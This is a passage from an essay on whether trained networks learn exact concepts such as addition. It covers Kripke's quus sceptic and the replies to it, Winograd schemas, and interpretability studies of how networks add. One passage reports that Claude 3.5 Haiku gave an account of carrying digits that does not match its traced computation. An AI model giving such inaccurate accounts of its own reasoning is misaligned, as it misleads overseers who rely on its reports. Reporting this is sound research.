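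Piantadosi and colleagues answer that combining old parts can produce something new. If thinking is a kind of computation, a small set of operations can in principle build any concept, including "carburettor". Carey (2014) goes further and argues that children can acquire new basic concepts, not just new combinations. She was replying to the philosopher Georges Rey, who had objected that she confused having a concept with showing that one has it.

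Fodor seems right that the counting program was among the possible combinations from the start, but only in the sense that anyone who knows the alphabet already has every novel in English. A two-knower who hands over a fistful of toys when asked for five can't yet use the concept of five, even if it could be built from concepts the child already has. Gaining the ability to use it is what "learning" ordinarily means.

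Fodor's argument also doesn't count against machines in particular. Before training begins, a neural network's design determines which functions it can compute, and training selects among them. If this means the network never really learns an exact concept, the same reasoning applies to people, as he intended.

### The trophy and the suitcase

Saba also offers a practical test from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. In the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too small", the word "it" refers to the suitcase. If "small" becomes "big", it refers to the trophy. Saba says in The Gradient that "small" and "big" occur in the same contexts with equal probability, so the two sentences are statistically equivalent and statistics cannot even approximate the difference. He calculates that a data-driven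 system would have to train on about 40 million variations of the sentence, because it would treat "bag", "suitcase" and "briefcase" as unrelated words.

Neither assumption holds for a neural network. Words that behave alike get similar vectors, so what the network learns about suitcases can carry over to bags, as with Pereira's hidden classes. The network also processes "small" and "big" together with the words around them. In other texts, people buy a larger suitcase when the first is too small, so "too small" predicts different continuations after "suitcase" than after "trophy".

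Networks had passed this test before Saba's essay appeared. In 2019, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues released WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar puzzles. After further training on about 40,000 of them, a language model called RoBERTa answered about 90% of Levesque's original puzzles correctly. Those 40,000 puzzles were a thousandth of the number Saba calculated, although RoBERTa had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary text.

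The original puzzles had been on the internet for years, so some of them may have been in the model's training data. Sakaguchi and colleagues filtered their own collection to remove puzzles that simple word associations could solve. On these harder puzzles, RoBERTa scored 79%, compared with 94% for people. In 2023, OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4, given only a few worked examples in its prompt. Models released since then are far more capable and would probably score higher.

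These scores contradict Saba's claim that statistics can't even approximate the meaning of such sentences. The systems still make mistakes, but so do people, and as with sums, a mistake doesn't by itself show a lack of understanding.

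## What makes "plus" mean addition

A rule that adds normally but gives 5 for very long numbers is as exact as addition. Everyday sums fit both rules, so they underdetermine which one a learner should infer. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke turned this into a problem about meaning by asking what makes it true that a person who says "plus" means addition, rather than another operation that agrees with every answer the person has ever given.

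Kripke found the problem in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. He presented the argument as it struck him, and warned that Wittgenstein might not have approved of his version.

### The sceptic's challenge

Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. (Everybody has some such limit, though it is usually much higher.) Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because the person has always used "plus" for an operation called quus:

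x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has done so far fits this definition. The sceptic questions whether the person's word "plus" stood for addition. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic doesn't deny that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125.

The sceptic also grants the person a perfect memory and access to every fact about their own mind and behaviour. If none of these facts favours addition, then there was no fact about what the person meant by "plus" yesterday, rather than a fact they couldn't know. It follows that nothing settles what they mean by it today either.

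According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), a satisfactory answer must pick out addition rather than quus, and it must show that the person was justified in answering 125 and didn't just guess. Most philosophers accept the first condition but disagree about what the second requires.

Nelson Goodman had raised a similar puzzle about prediction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). In a common version, something is "grue" if it is green before, say, 2100 and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far fits both "green" and "grue", but the two words lead to different predictions for 2101. Goodman asked which prediction the evidence supports. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes a speaker's "green" mean green instead of grue.

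### Explanations, images and feelings

Kripke's sceptic can also challenge the natural reply that the person learned a method for adding, not just a set of examples. To add 68 and 57, one can count out 68 marbles, count out another 57, push the heaps together and count them all. The sceptic suggests that by "count" the person may always have meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless the marbles come from two combined heaps, one of which had 57 or more, in which case the result is 5. Explaining "count" takes more words, and the sceptic can reinterpret those too.

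The two rules that define addition in the proof of 1 + 1 = 2 have the same problem. They are supposed to hold for every pair of numbers, but the person has also used the word "every" only finitely many times.

Mental images don't help, because a picture of a green patch fits green things and grue things equally well. Kripke also considered the idea that meaning addition by "plus" comes with a special feeling. He compared the feeling to a headache that someone gets whenever they think of the plus sign. They couldn't work out from the headache whether to answer 125 or 5.

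### What a speaker would have said

The most widely discussed reply to Kripke is that a speaker means addition by "plus" if they are disposed to answer with the sum. A disposition is a property that depends on what would happen in certain conditions. For example, a glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile, because it would break if someone dropped it. Similarly, a speaker's dispositions cover not only the questions they have answered but also the many more they would have answered if someone had asked.

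This reply easily deals with the original version of quus, because someone who answers 125 the first time they hear "68 + 57" was presumably already disposed to do so. Kripke objected that dispositions are finite and include dispositions to make mistakes.

The first problem is that some numbers are too long for anyone to add. Reading a trillion-digit number aloud at one digit per second would take more than 30,000 years, so nobody is disposed to give any answer to a sum of two such numbers. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for numbers too long for the speaker to handle. All the speaker's dispositions then fit both operations.

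The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the second problem with Smith, who always forgets to carry and therefore answers 28 to 19 + 19. Smith seems to be adding badly. But if the meaning of Smith's "plus" depends only on the answers Smith is disposed to give, then it stands for an operation without carrying, and 28 is correct. The frog that snaps at bees posed the same difficulty, since a theory that counts every response as correct cannot allow for mistakes.

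Kripke thought that both problems came from a deeper one. Someone who means addition should answer 125, whether or not they will, but a disposition is a fact about what they will do. Reiland (2024) argues in *Rule‐Following II* that this objection works against theories of what words mean but not against theories of what thoughts are about. People use words on purpose, so the meaning of a word has to guide them. Representing something in thought can't always be done on purpose, because acting on purpose already requires thoughts. The distinction matters for neural networks because much of the debate about them concerns what their internal states represent. The problems of finitude and error still apply to those states.

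### Why a machine does not settle it

Kripke argued that we can't explain what a person means by "plus" by pointing to the operation a pocket calculator carries out, even though the calculator seems to have the rule for addition built into it. "The calculator" could mean the machine's program or the physical device. A written program is another set of instructions, which the sceptic can reinterpret like any other. The device has only finitely many parts, and these can break.

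Kripke argued that we can't say the device adds except when it malfunctions, because nothing in the device itself determines what counts as a malfunction. That depends on the program its designer intended it to run, and a designer could even have planned to make use of slipping gears or melting wires.

A circuit that stores numbers in eight binary digits can represent only 0 to 255. If it adds 200 and 100, it drops the part that doesn't fit and gives 44, which is 300 − 256. That would be an error in a shop's till, but it is the right answer in a device that tracks a wheel's position in 256 steps per turn. The two circuits can be physically identical, so whether one of them is working correctly depends on what someone built it to do or uses it for.

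Kripke discussed machines to find out whether they could explain how people mean addition. They can't, because people's intentions determine what counts as a machine working correctly, and the sceptic is asking about those intentions. This doesn't show that people add and machines only appear to. Schaengold, whose essay on computers and mathematics follows Kripke, needs a further reason to think that a person's brain escapes the problem. James Ross offered one when he used quus to argue that adding can't be a physical process. "The argument that exact thought cannot be physical" examines his reasoning.

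### Dispositions under ideal conditions

Defenders of dispositions usually reply that a person would give the sum of any two numbers under ideal conditions, with a long enough life and enough memory. Kripke answered that nobody knows what someone with so much extra brain matter would do. They might go mad, or start following a rule like quus. Defenders could stipulate that the person still carries out their intention to add, but this assumes that the person means addition, which is what the sceptic wants explained.

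Simon Blackburn pointed out that ordinary dispositions also extend to situations that never arise. A glass would break if someone struck it near Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be there without any change to its nature, whereas a person who could add such enormous numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. He added that a person with such a brain could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't mean they have the potential to do so now. In *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions*, Guardo (2012) develops Boghossian's suggestion and concludes that the dispositions this theory relies on do not exist.

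Jared Warren's more recent version, as Reiland describes it, builds complex dispositions out of simple ones. Column addition shows how this could work. Each column contains two digits and sometimes a carried 1, so there are only 200 cases to know. Someone who handles each case correctly and then moves one column to the left has a method for adding numbers of any length.

A person may still get a long sum wrong. Someone who gets each column right 99.9% of the time has only about a 37% chance of getting 1,000 columns right in a row. Warren therefore counts only answers that are stable under checking and given in normal situations, when the person isn't, for example, drunk or exhausted. Checking would correct most slips in a long sum, and one can describe being sober without mentioning what the person means.

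Critics have challenged both parts of this answer. Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu argue that sobriety doesn't rule out a person who means some odd function and consistently gives wrong answers for it. Guardo, in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, asks why the error-free dispositions should determine meaning when the person also has dispositions to make mistakes. ("Kripkenstein" is a nickname for Wittgenstein as Kripke read him.) *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* (2025) claims that what a speaker means can fail to match what they are disposed to do, even under Warren's conditions.

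Building the method from small steps makes the sceptic's alternative less plausible. To switch to answering 5 after a trillion columns, a person would need something that kept count of the columns, and nothing in people who add seems to do this. But no one would keep going for a trillion columns either. Describing people as adders who run out of time means treating moving to the next column as part of the method and running out of time as interference. That again requires a standard of correct working, and Guardo asks where that standard comes from.

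### Simplicity

Addition is simpler than quus, and a learner that prefers simple rules will choose it. Suppose each extra bit in a rule's description halves the probability that a learner gives it at the start, as in some models based on Bayes' rule, and suppose quus takes 10 more bits than plus. Then

P(plus) / P(quus) = 2¹⁰ = 1,024

If plus and quus are the only candidates, plus starts with a probability of about 99.9%. When the learner sees that 20 plus 30 is 50, both rules fit equally well, so Bayes' rule multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and their ratio stays at 1,024 to 1. A million more sums of numbers below 57 would not change it. A reliable report that 68 plus 57 is 125 would nearly eliminate this version of quus, but it would not eliminate a version that matches addition until the numbers reach a million.

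The learner's confidence in plus over quus therefore comes entirely from how it measures length. Goodman had noticed a similar problem with colours. The word "bleen" means blue before 2100 and green from then on. In a language whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen", "green" would need the longer definition, grue before 2100 and bleen afterwards. Likewise, a programming language with quus as a basic operation would need an extra clause to define plus.

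Two learners could see the same sums below 57 and answer 68 plus 57 differently because they prefer different rules. But the preference affects their answers only through the rule each learner adopts, and a learner that came upon the same rule by luck would give the same answers. So a preference for simplicity can explain how someone came to add, but it doesn't explain what adding is.

A learner's preference for simplicity also makes no difference to its behaviour with numbers too long for it to handle. For those numbers, only someone interpreting the learner could appeal to simplicity, by choosing the simplest description of what the learner means. Kripke objected that simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses about some fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any such fact.

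The philosopher David Lewis answered this in 1983 by proposing that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that things that share them really are alike. On this theory, what a person means is the most natural meaning that fits their behaviour. Cases of adding are all alike in a way that cases of quadding aren't, because quus does one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. Simplicity therefore helps determine what someone meant, as well as being evidence of it.

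Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another objection is that people know what they mean by "plus" without working out which operation is most natural. Reiland accepts that naturalness can't guide anyone's use of a word, but thinks Lewis was mainly explaining what thoughts are about, where no such guidance is needed. Restricted to thoughts, Lewis's theory is one of the better answers to the sceptic. Its main weakness is that it lacks a precise account of what makes one function more natural than another.

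### One example that settles every case

Some recent mathematics makes the idea of continuing in the same way precise for operations on lists. Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025), in *Filter Equivariant Functions*, start from Kripke's quus and ask when one example can determine all the others. (The first author is Owen Lewis, not the philosopher.)

Suppose an operation turns the list [2, 3] into [3, 2]. It might reverse every list, or it might reverse only two-item lists and leave longer ones unchanged. Lewis and colleagues impose two conditions. First, replacing the items with others before the operation must give the same result as replacing them afterward, so the operation cannot depend on which items the list contains. Second, the same must hold for removing all items of a certain kind.

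These conditions determine what happens to [2, 4, 3]. Removing the 4 leaves [2, 3], which becomes [3, 2], so 3 must come before 2 in the full result. Removing the 3 leaves [2, 4], which becomes [4, 2] because the operation ignores the values of the items, so 4 must also come before 2. Removing the 2 similarly shows that 3 must come before 4. The only possible result is [3, 4, 2]. An operation that left the three-item list unchanged would break the second condition, because removing the 4 from its result would give [2, 3] instead of [3, 2].

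The same reasoning works for a list of any length, so the single example [2, 3] fixes the operation. Similarly, if raising either number by 1 always raises the result by 1, then 0 + 0 = 0 fixes every other sum. Quus violates this condition, since 56 quus 1 is 57 but 57 quus 1 is 5.

These results partly answer Boghossian's complaint, because they define a kind of regularity that applies to functions. But this regularity doesn't separate all ordinary rules from strange ones. Lewis and colleagues mention an operation that repeats the first item once, the second twice, the third three times and so on. The rule is clear, but it breaks the second condition because removing an item changes the positions of those after it.

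The conditions must also hold for every list, which no finite set of examples can show. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic could question their symmetries too. The practical value of the result is that a learner with such a condition built into its design would need very little data to reach the exact rule.

### Agreement with other people

Kripke attributed to Wittgenstein a "sceptical solution". It accepts that no fact about an individual settles what they mean, and instead describes when people are entitled to say that someone means addition by "plus". They can say this if the person's answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases, and if any mistakes look like slips in the same procedure. Answering 5 to 68 plus 57 wouldn't look like such a slip. These judgements are useful because, for example, a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts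 the same way.

A whole community has also added only finitely many numbers, so its combined answers fit both addition and quus-like rules. This is not an objection to Kripke's view, because he offered agreement only as a condition for judging that someone means addition. It would be decisive if he had offered agreement as the missing fact that makes "plus" mean addition.

Boghossian's criticism is more serious. The sentence "Jones means addition by 'plus'" can be used correctly or incorrectly, even if people use it only to sort reliable grocers from unreliable ones. Something must then determine the rule for using it, but the sceptic has denied that anything determines any rule. The sceptical solution therefore seems to need determinate meanings.

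### Meaning as a basic fact

Other philosophers hold that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact, which nothing more fundamental explains. Kripke called this reply desperate, though he admitted that it might be irrefutable. He found it mysterious how a state of a finite mind could contain the right answers to infinitely many sums, and how people could know without inference that they were in such a state.

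Boghossian is sympathetic to this view of thoughts, though not of words, and points out that Kripke never showed such states were impossible. John McDowell thinks the problem arises because the sceptic wrongly assumes that a person must interpret whatever is in their mind before it can guide what they do. In his view, someone who understands "plus" ordinarily just adds, without interpreting anything first.

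McDowell seems right that people don't usually interpret a rule before they follow it, but this doesn't explain what makes one way of continuing correct. The view that meaning is basic also gives little help in deciding whether a machine means anything, because if nothing else about a system explains what it means, examining its behaviour or parts may not settle the question. That would be as much a problem for someone who denies that machines mean addition as for someone who claims they do.

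### Dispositions without correctness

Guardo (2025), in *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism*, accepts more of the sceptic's conclusion. He agrees that nobody intends a particular thing by a word, and so there are no standards of correctness for using it. But he argues that people can still understand one another if they are disposed to use words in similar ways, and he proposes to think of meaning as this agreement. For an isolated speaker, he appeals to the stability of their dispositions over time.

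This avoids the two problems with dispositions, since the theory no longer has to cover infinitely many sums or explain why some answers are mistakes. But while Smith's answer of 28 to 19 + 19 would differ from other people's, nothing about the meaning of "plus" would make it wrong. Agreement also comes in degrees, so the word would not have the exact meaning that premise 2 requires, whoever used it. A trained model would share people's meaning to the extent that its answers matched theirs.

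### Kripke's challenge to language models

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They say these models put into practice the idea that a word's meaning is its pattern of use. The training text takes the place of the speaker's past sums. Because that text is finite, it doesn't determine how a model should continue beyond it, and testing the model on new examples only adds another finite set of cases.

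They consider several replies. A trained model has something like dispositions, because it assigns probabilities to sequences it has never processed, but they ask how anyone could know that these are dispositions for plus and not quus. They accept that transformers can in principle carry out any computable procedure, but note that a particular model may not have learned the right one. They also reject the appeal to learning in the limit, which Gold studied, because it assumes that words keep the same meaning as examples accumulate. This is a fair answer to someone who uses Gold's result against the sceptic, but it does not affect the result itself, which is about whether a learner can reach a rule that is already fixed.

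Barman and colleagues think experience needs to be combined with two abilities, and they propose testing both. One is abstraction, or replacing particular values with variables. In one example, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to produce the formula (a − b − c) × d, and then apply it to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each.

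Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, two openly available models, solved the second problem directly in 92% and 90% of 214 such pairs. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 87% and 72%. With much larger quantities, Qwen3-32B's score fell to 44%. It often had the right formula but miscalculated the result.

The other ability is recursion, or applying a procedure repeatedly to its own output. Barman and colleagues gave models the rule for column addition and told them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to zero. Only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit sums had every written step correct, so the model often reached the right answer without properly following the rule.

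In a separate experiment, they trained smaller models on additions up to a certain length and then tested them on longer ones:

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column markers | 20 digits | 92% | 73% | 34% |
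| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 99% | 14% | 2% |

The column markers showed which digits belonged together but not how to carry. Barman and colleagues accept that the learner extended the rule mostly because of this built-in structure. As with the conditions on lists, how a learner handles new cases depends heavily on what its design adds to the examples.

These results are useful for understanding the models tested, but Kripke's argument did not predict them. The sceptic's point would still apply if a model got every sum right at every length tried. A model that fails on long numbers may still mean addition by "plus", since people also make more errors in longer sums. If the model's mistakes follow no simple pattern, David Lewis's theory would favour interpreting it as a poor adder rather than as a perfect calculator of some very complicated function.

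The experiments also provide little evidence about the best current systems, because they used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and those in the table had at most 7 billion. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that tools or training on intermediate steps might extend the range. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports a more favourable result from tasks modelled on invented languages. Some models followed every rule to some extent, and every model showed some evidence of following all but the hardest.

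### People, machines and norms

Boghossian observed that the sceptic's argument relies on features of content, not on facts about what has the content. It therefore applies to anything that supposedly means something, whether a person or a machine. It also doesn't rely on probability, so it applies to a calculator that never makes a random choice as much as to a language model.

Anyone who uses the argument to deny that a trained model means addition therefore needs to explain why it doesn't apply equally to people. If the sceptic is right, nobody's "plus" has a determinate meaning, and premise 2 fails for that word. If the sceptic is wrong, some fact gives people's "plus" its meaning, and the question is whether the same kind of fact could hold for a machine. On the theories that appeal to dispositions or naturalness, the answer depends largely on what the machine does and how.

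One proposed difference between people and models is that people correct one another as part of a shared practice. Barman and colleagues say that this ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, while a model being tested is checked only against a fixed record of past judgements. In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) define a symbol as the expression of a social norm. They think a machine could learn what symbols mean by using them with others and pursuing its own goals in the world.

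The contrast with a model under test is real, but it is weaker over the model's whole history, because developers and users judge its answers and later training can change how it responds. A checker that rewards correct sums also applies a standard that doesn't depend on what the model tends to say. The checker is another finite machine, and its programmer had to mean addition, but a child's teacher is finite too, and nobody thinks this prevents the child from learning to add.

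Hannah Ginsborg locates the difference in the individual. According to Reiland, she holds that a person who continues a series is disposed to go on in a certain way and also takes this to be correct in light of what came before. Taking it to be correct is meant to distinguish people from automata, which merely respond. Critics reply that a sceptic can ask whether the person takes the answer to be correct or only "quorrect", which coincides with "correct" until a certain date and differs afterwards. Ginsborg thinks the concept of correctness is a special case that can't be reinterpreted this way, but Reiland thinks this claim needs more support.

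If Ginsborg is right, a network could give the correct sum every time and still lack something that a person has. Such norms may also be necessary for understanding, as "Whether models understand" discusses. But she denies that an automaton understands "plus" on the grounds that it doesn't take its answers to be correct, and this reason applies equally to an ordinary calculator, which has learned nothing from data.

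## What trained networks do when they add

Researchers can inspect every parameter and intermediate number in a trained network as it adds. They can record what happens between "36 + 59 =" and "95", change part of it, and check whether the answer changes. Changing a part, which Pearl calls an intervention, gives better evidence than observation alone, because a network may contain a tidy pattern that has no influence on its answers.

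### Adding on a circle

The best-understood case is a very small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. In this kind of addition, the count goes back to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 is 7, just as five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. There are 12,769 possible addition problems, and the network trained on 30% of them.

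The network first memorised the sums it was trained on. Its accuracy on those sums quickly reached 100%, while its accuracy on the rest stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums also rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call a late jump like this grokking.

By then the network was using trigonometry. It placed each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, where k is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle. With k = 1, the number 100 lies 100/113 of the way around and 20 lies 20/113. Adding the two angles gives 120/113 of a turn, which is one full turn plus 7/113, so the sum ends at the position of 7.

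The network represents a point on the circle by its two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. To combine two points, it uses identities that many people learn at school:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Attention and the layer's neurons, which are units that each compute one number from a vector, do this part of the work. The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

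cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its highest value, 1, when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For c between 0 and 112, this happens only when c is the true sum.

One circle would not separate the answers well, because a cosine is nearly flat around its peak and some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. If all five had equal weight, which slightly simplifies the real network, some of the scores for 100 + 20 would be:

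| Answer | Circle with k = 14 | All five circles |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 23, the correct one. Different circles give high scores to different wrong answers, but they all give a high score to the right one. In the real network, the gap between the right answer's score and the others was large enough that the average log loss on sums outside the training set was 0.00000024, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.9999998 for the correct answer.

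The causal evidence for this account is strong. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores, its predictions became much worse. When they removed everything except those five, the loss fell by 70%. They replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas made of sines and cosines, and the accuracy stayed the same.

They also measured how far the circle method had developed at each point in training. During the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Between then and about pass 9,400, the circle method gradually formed alongside the memorised answers. Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the parameters, then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new sums jumped. As in the simulations by Ramscar and colleagues, gradual change produced a sudden improvement.

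Premise 1 is false for this network. The network was trained only to give high probabilities to the right answers, but it computes those probabilities by carrying out an addition. The cosines are rounded decimals, but choosing the highest score still gives an exact result. Researchers can test every sum the network could receive, so it cannot depart from addition on some untested pair, as quus does. The example is limited because the network only adds and never has to deal with longer numbers.

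Networks do not all learn the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found different mechanisms under different training settings, but argues that one abstract algorithm underlies them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the frequencies a network ends up with to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some of the random starting parameters are better placed than others.

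Small networks can also learn ordinary addition, where nothing wraps around and digits have to be carried. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained an accurate model for six-digit sums and worked out its algorithm. They then copied the model's parts into a larger network and trained that network mostly on subtraction. The larger network reused the copied parts for both addition and subtraction.

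### Numbers on a helix

Language models learn addition from general text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined how three models, all small by current standards, add numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%.

In each model, the vector for a number contains a structure that Kantamneni and Tegmark call a helix, which resembles a spiral staircase. One part rises steadily with the size of the number, and other parts go around in circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle that repeats every 10 tracks the last digit, so 36 and 56 occupy the same place on it. The one that repeats every 2 tracks whether the number is even. Describing the helix takes nine numbers, one for the rise and two for each circle, while a full vector in GPT-J has 4,096.

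Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to check that the models use this structure. For example, a researcher can run the model on 36 + 59 and save the vector at "36", then run it on 12 + 59 and replace the vector at "12" with the saved one. If the score for 95 rises, the saved vector contains information that the model uses to add. They tested both the original vectors and versions rebuilt from the nine helix numbers. At the most effective layer of GPT-J, the originals raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34 points on average and the helix versions by 7.21. Versions rebuilt from an ordinary polynomial curve with as many terms raised it by only 3.09.

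They also traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention first copies the two helices to the position of the equals sign, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then produce the helix for the sum, and later layers turn this helix into scores for the possible answers. They call this method the Clock algorithm because it resembles the small network's method of the same name.

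Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the neurons combine the two helices, though they suspect it uses the identity for cos(a + b). The model they understand best gets a fifth of its sums wrong. The evidence for the sum's helix was weaker in Llama 3.1-8B, which probably uses other methods as well.

More than 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10. Answers that are 10 too low are not more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, as they would be if the model were failing to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the problem arises when the model converts the helix into an answer. The model's scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct sum also score highly.

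When GPT-J gets a sum wrong, it usually has the last digit right and the tens wrong, unlike people estimating the number of dots in a display, who are most likely to miss by a little. Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested how well a model could add using only the approximate size of each number. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly (R² = 0.997) and added numbers by their positions on it. For sums with answers below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J. Even a very precise estimate is a poor way to get exact answers, and the circles seem to account for the rest of GPT-J's accuracy.

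### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two versions of Llama 3, and reached a less favorable conclusion. They found that language models solve sums with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules, rather than with an algorithm or memorized answers.

They give the example of 226 − 68. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Another is active when the first number is even. No single neuron picks out 158. But suppose that some other neurons raise the scores of numbers that end in 8, and others raise the scores of numbers from 155 to 165. Then 158 is the only number whose score they all raise.

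Nikankin and colleagues identified the parts of Llama 3-8B that take part in arithmetic. The model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer, when they set everything else to its average value. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough for the arithmetic. A program then compared each of these neurons' activity with a list of simple patterns, and 91% of the neurons matched at least one.

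In the next experiment, the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed a particular rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on sums the rule applied to, and by less on other sums. It dropped much further when they switched off neurons belonging to several of the rules relevant to a sum. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. This is good evidence that these neurons produce the answers, but weaker evidence that "heuristic" is the right word for what they do, since the researchers chose the list of patterns themselves, as they acknowledge.

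The two studies partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a rule, but its activity also repeats every 10, as expected if its input came from the helix. The studies differ on whether the pieces form a single procedure. The errors offer some support for Nikankin and colleagues. Llama 3-8B had slightly more relevant neurons for the sums it got wrong than for the sums it got right, but those neurons together gave less support to the correct answer. Column addition, as children learn it, does not depend on accumulating support for an answer.

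Both studies used models that treat a number such as 226 as one token. A model that splits numbers into separate digits must combine them somehow, and may add quite differently.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models, adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives "near 92". The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95.

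The two paths work well together because exactly one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5. The closest one to 92 is 95, which is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away. The estimate can be wrong by as much as four in either direction and the answer is still exactly right, without any carrying. If the estimate is further off, the answer is wrong by exactly 10, which is also GPT-J's most common mistake. Premise 3 leaves out arrangements like this one, in which an approximate step helps produce an exact answer.

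The last-digit path works like a memorised table, and Lindsey and colleagues point out that many people have also memorised the sums of single digits. The model uses the same entry for 6 and 9 in places that do not look like sums. One is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of publication, 1995, is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998. The entry was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45.

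This is impressive evidence that the model has a reusable component for adding last digits, not just a memory of printed sums, but the method has limits. A single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a more readable substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million "features" that often correspond to something recognisable. They traced the paths in this substitute, then checked some of the steps by intervening in the original model. They say the method gives a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the published examples are cases where it worked.

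Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. Its answer described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Nothing in the traced calculation matches this description. They explain that the model learned to describe addition from texts in which people describe it, but developed its own way of adding separately during training. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it calculates, and so of whether it adds properly.

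### When the likelier answer wins

A program that adds and one that only counts words can give the same probabilities, so a better test is whether mistakes depend on how common the right answer is.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, argued that a system trained to predict text will be sensitive to the probability of its answer even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. Decoding a simple cipher is such a task, since the coded message fully determines the answer. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when the answer was an unlikely sequence of words.

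Bayes' rule suggests how this can happen. Suppose the model's decoding of the letters favours the correct message over a similar one by 20 to 1, but the similar message is 100 times as common in ordinary text. The combined odds are then 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong message. If the correct message were instead 100 times as common, the odds in its favour would be 2,000 to 1. Exact decoding would rule out the similar message, however common it was.

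Critics of trained models have a point, because GPT-4 decoded noisily and filled the gaps with what people usually write. But 13% accuracy is far too high for guesswork, since only one of an enormous number of unlikely word sequences is right. The model must have carried out at least some of the decoding.

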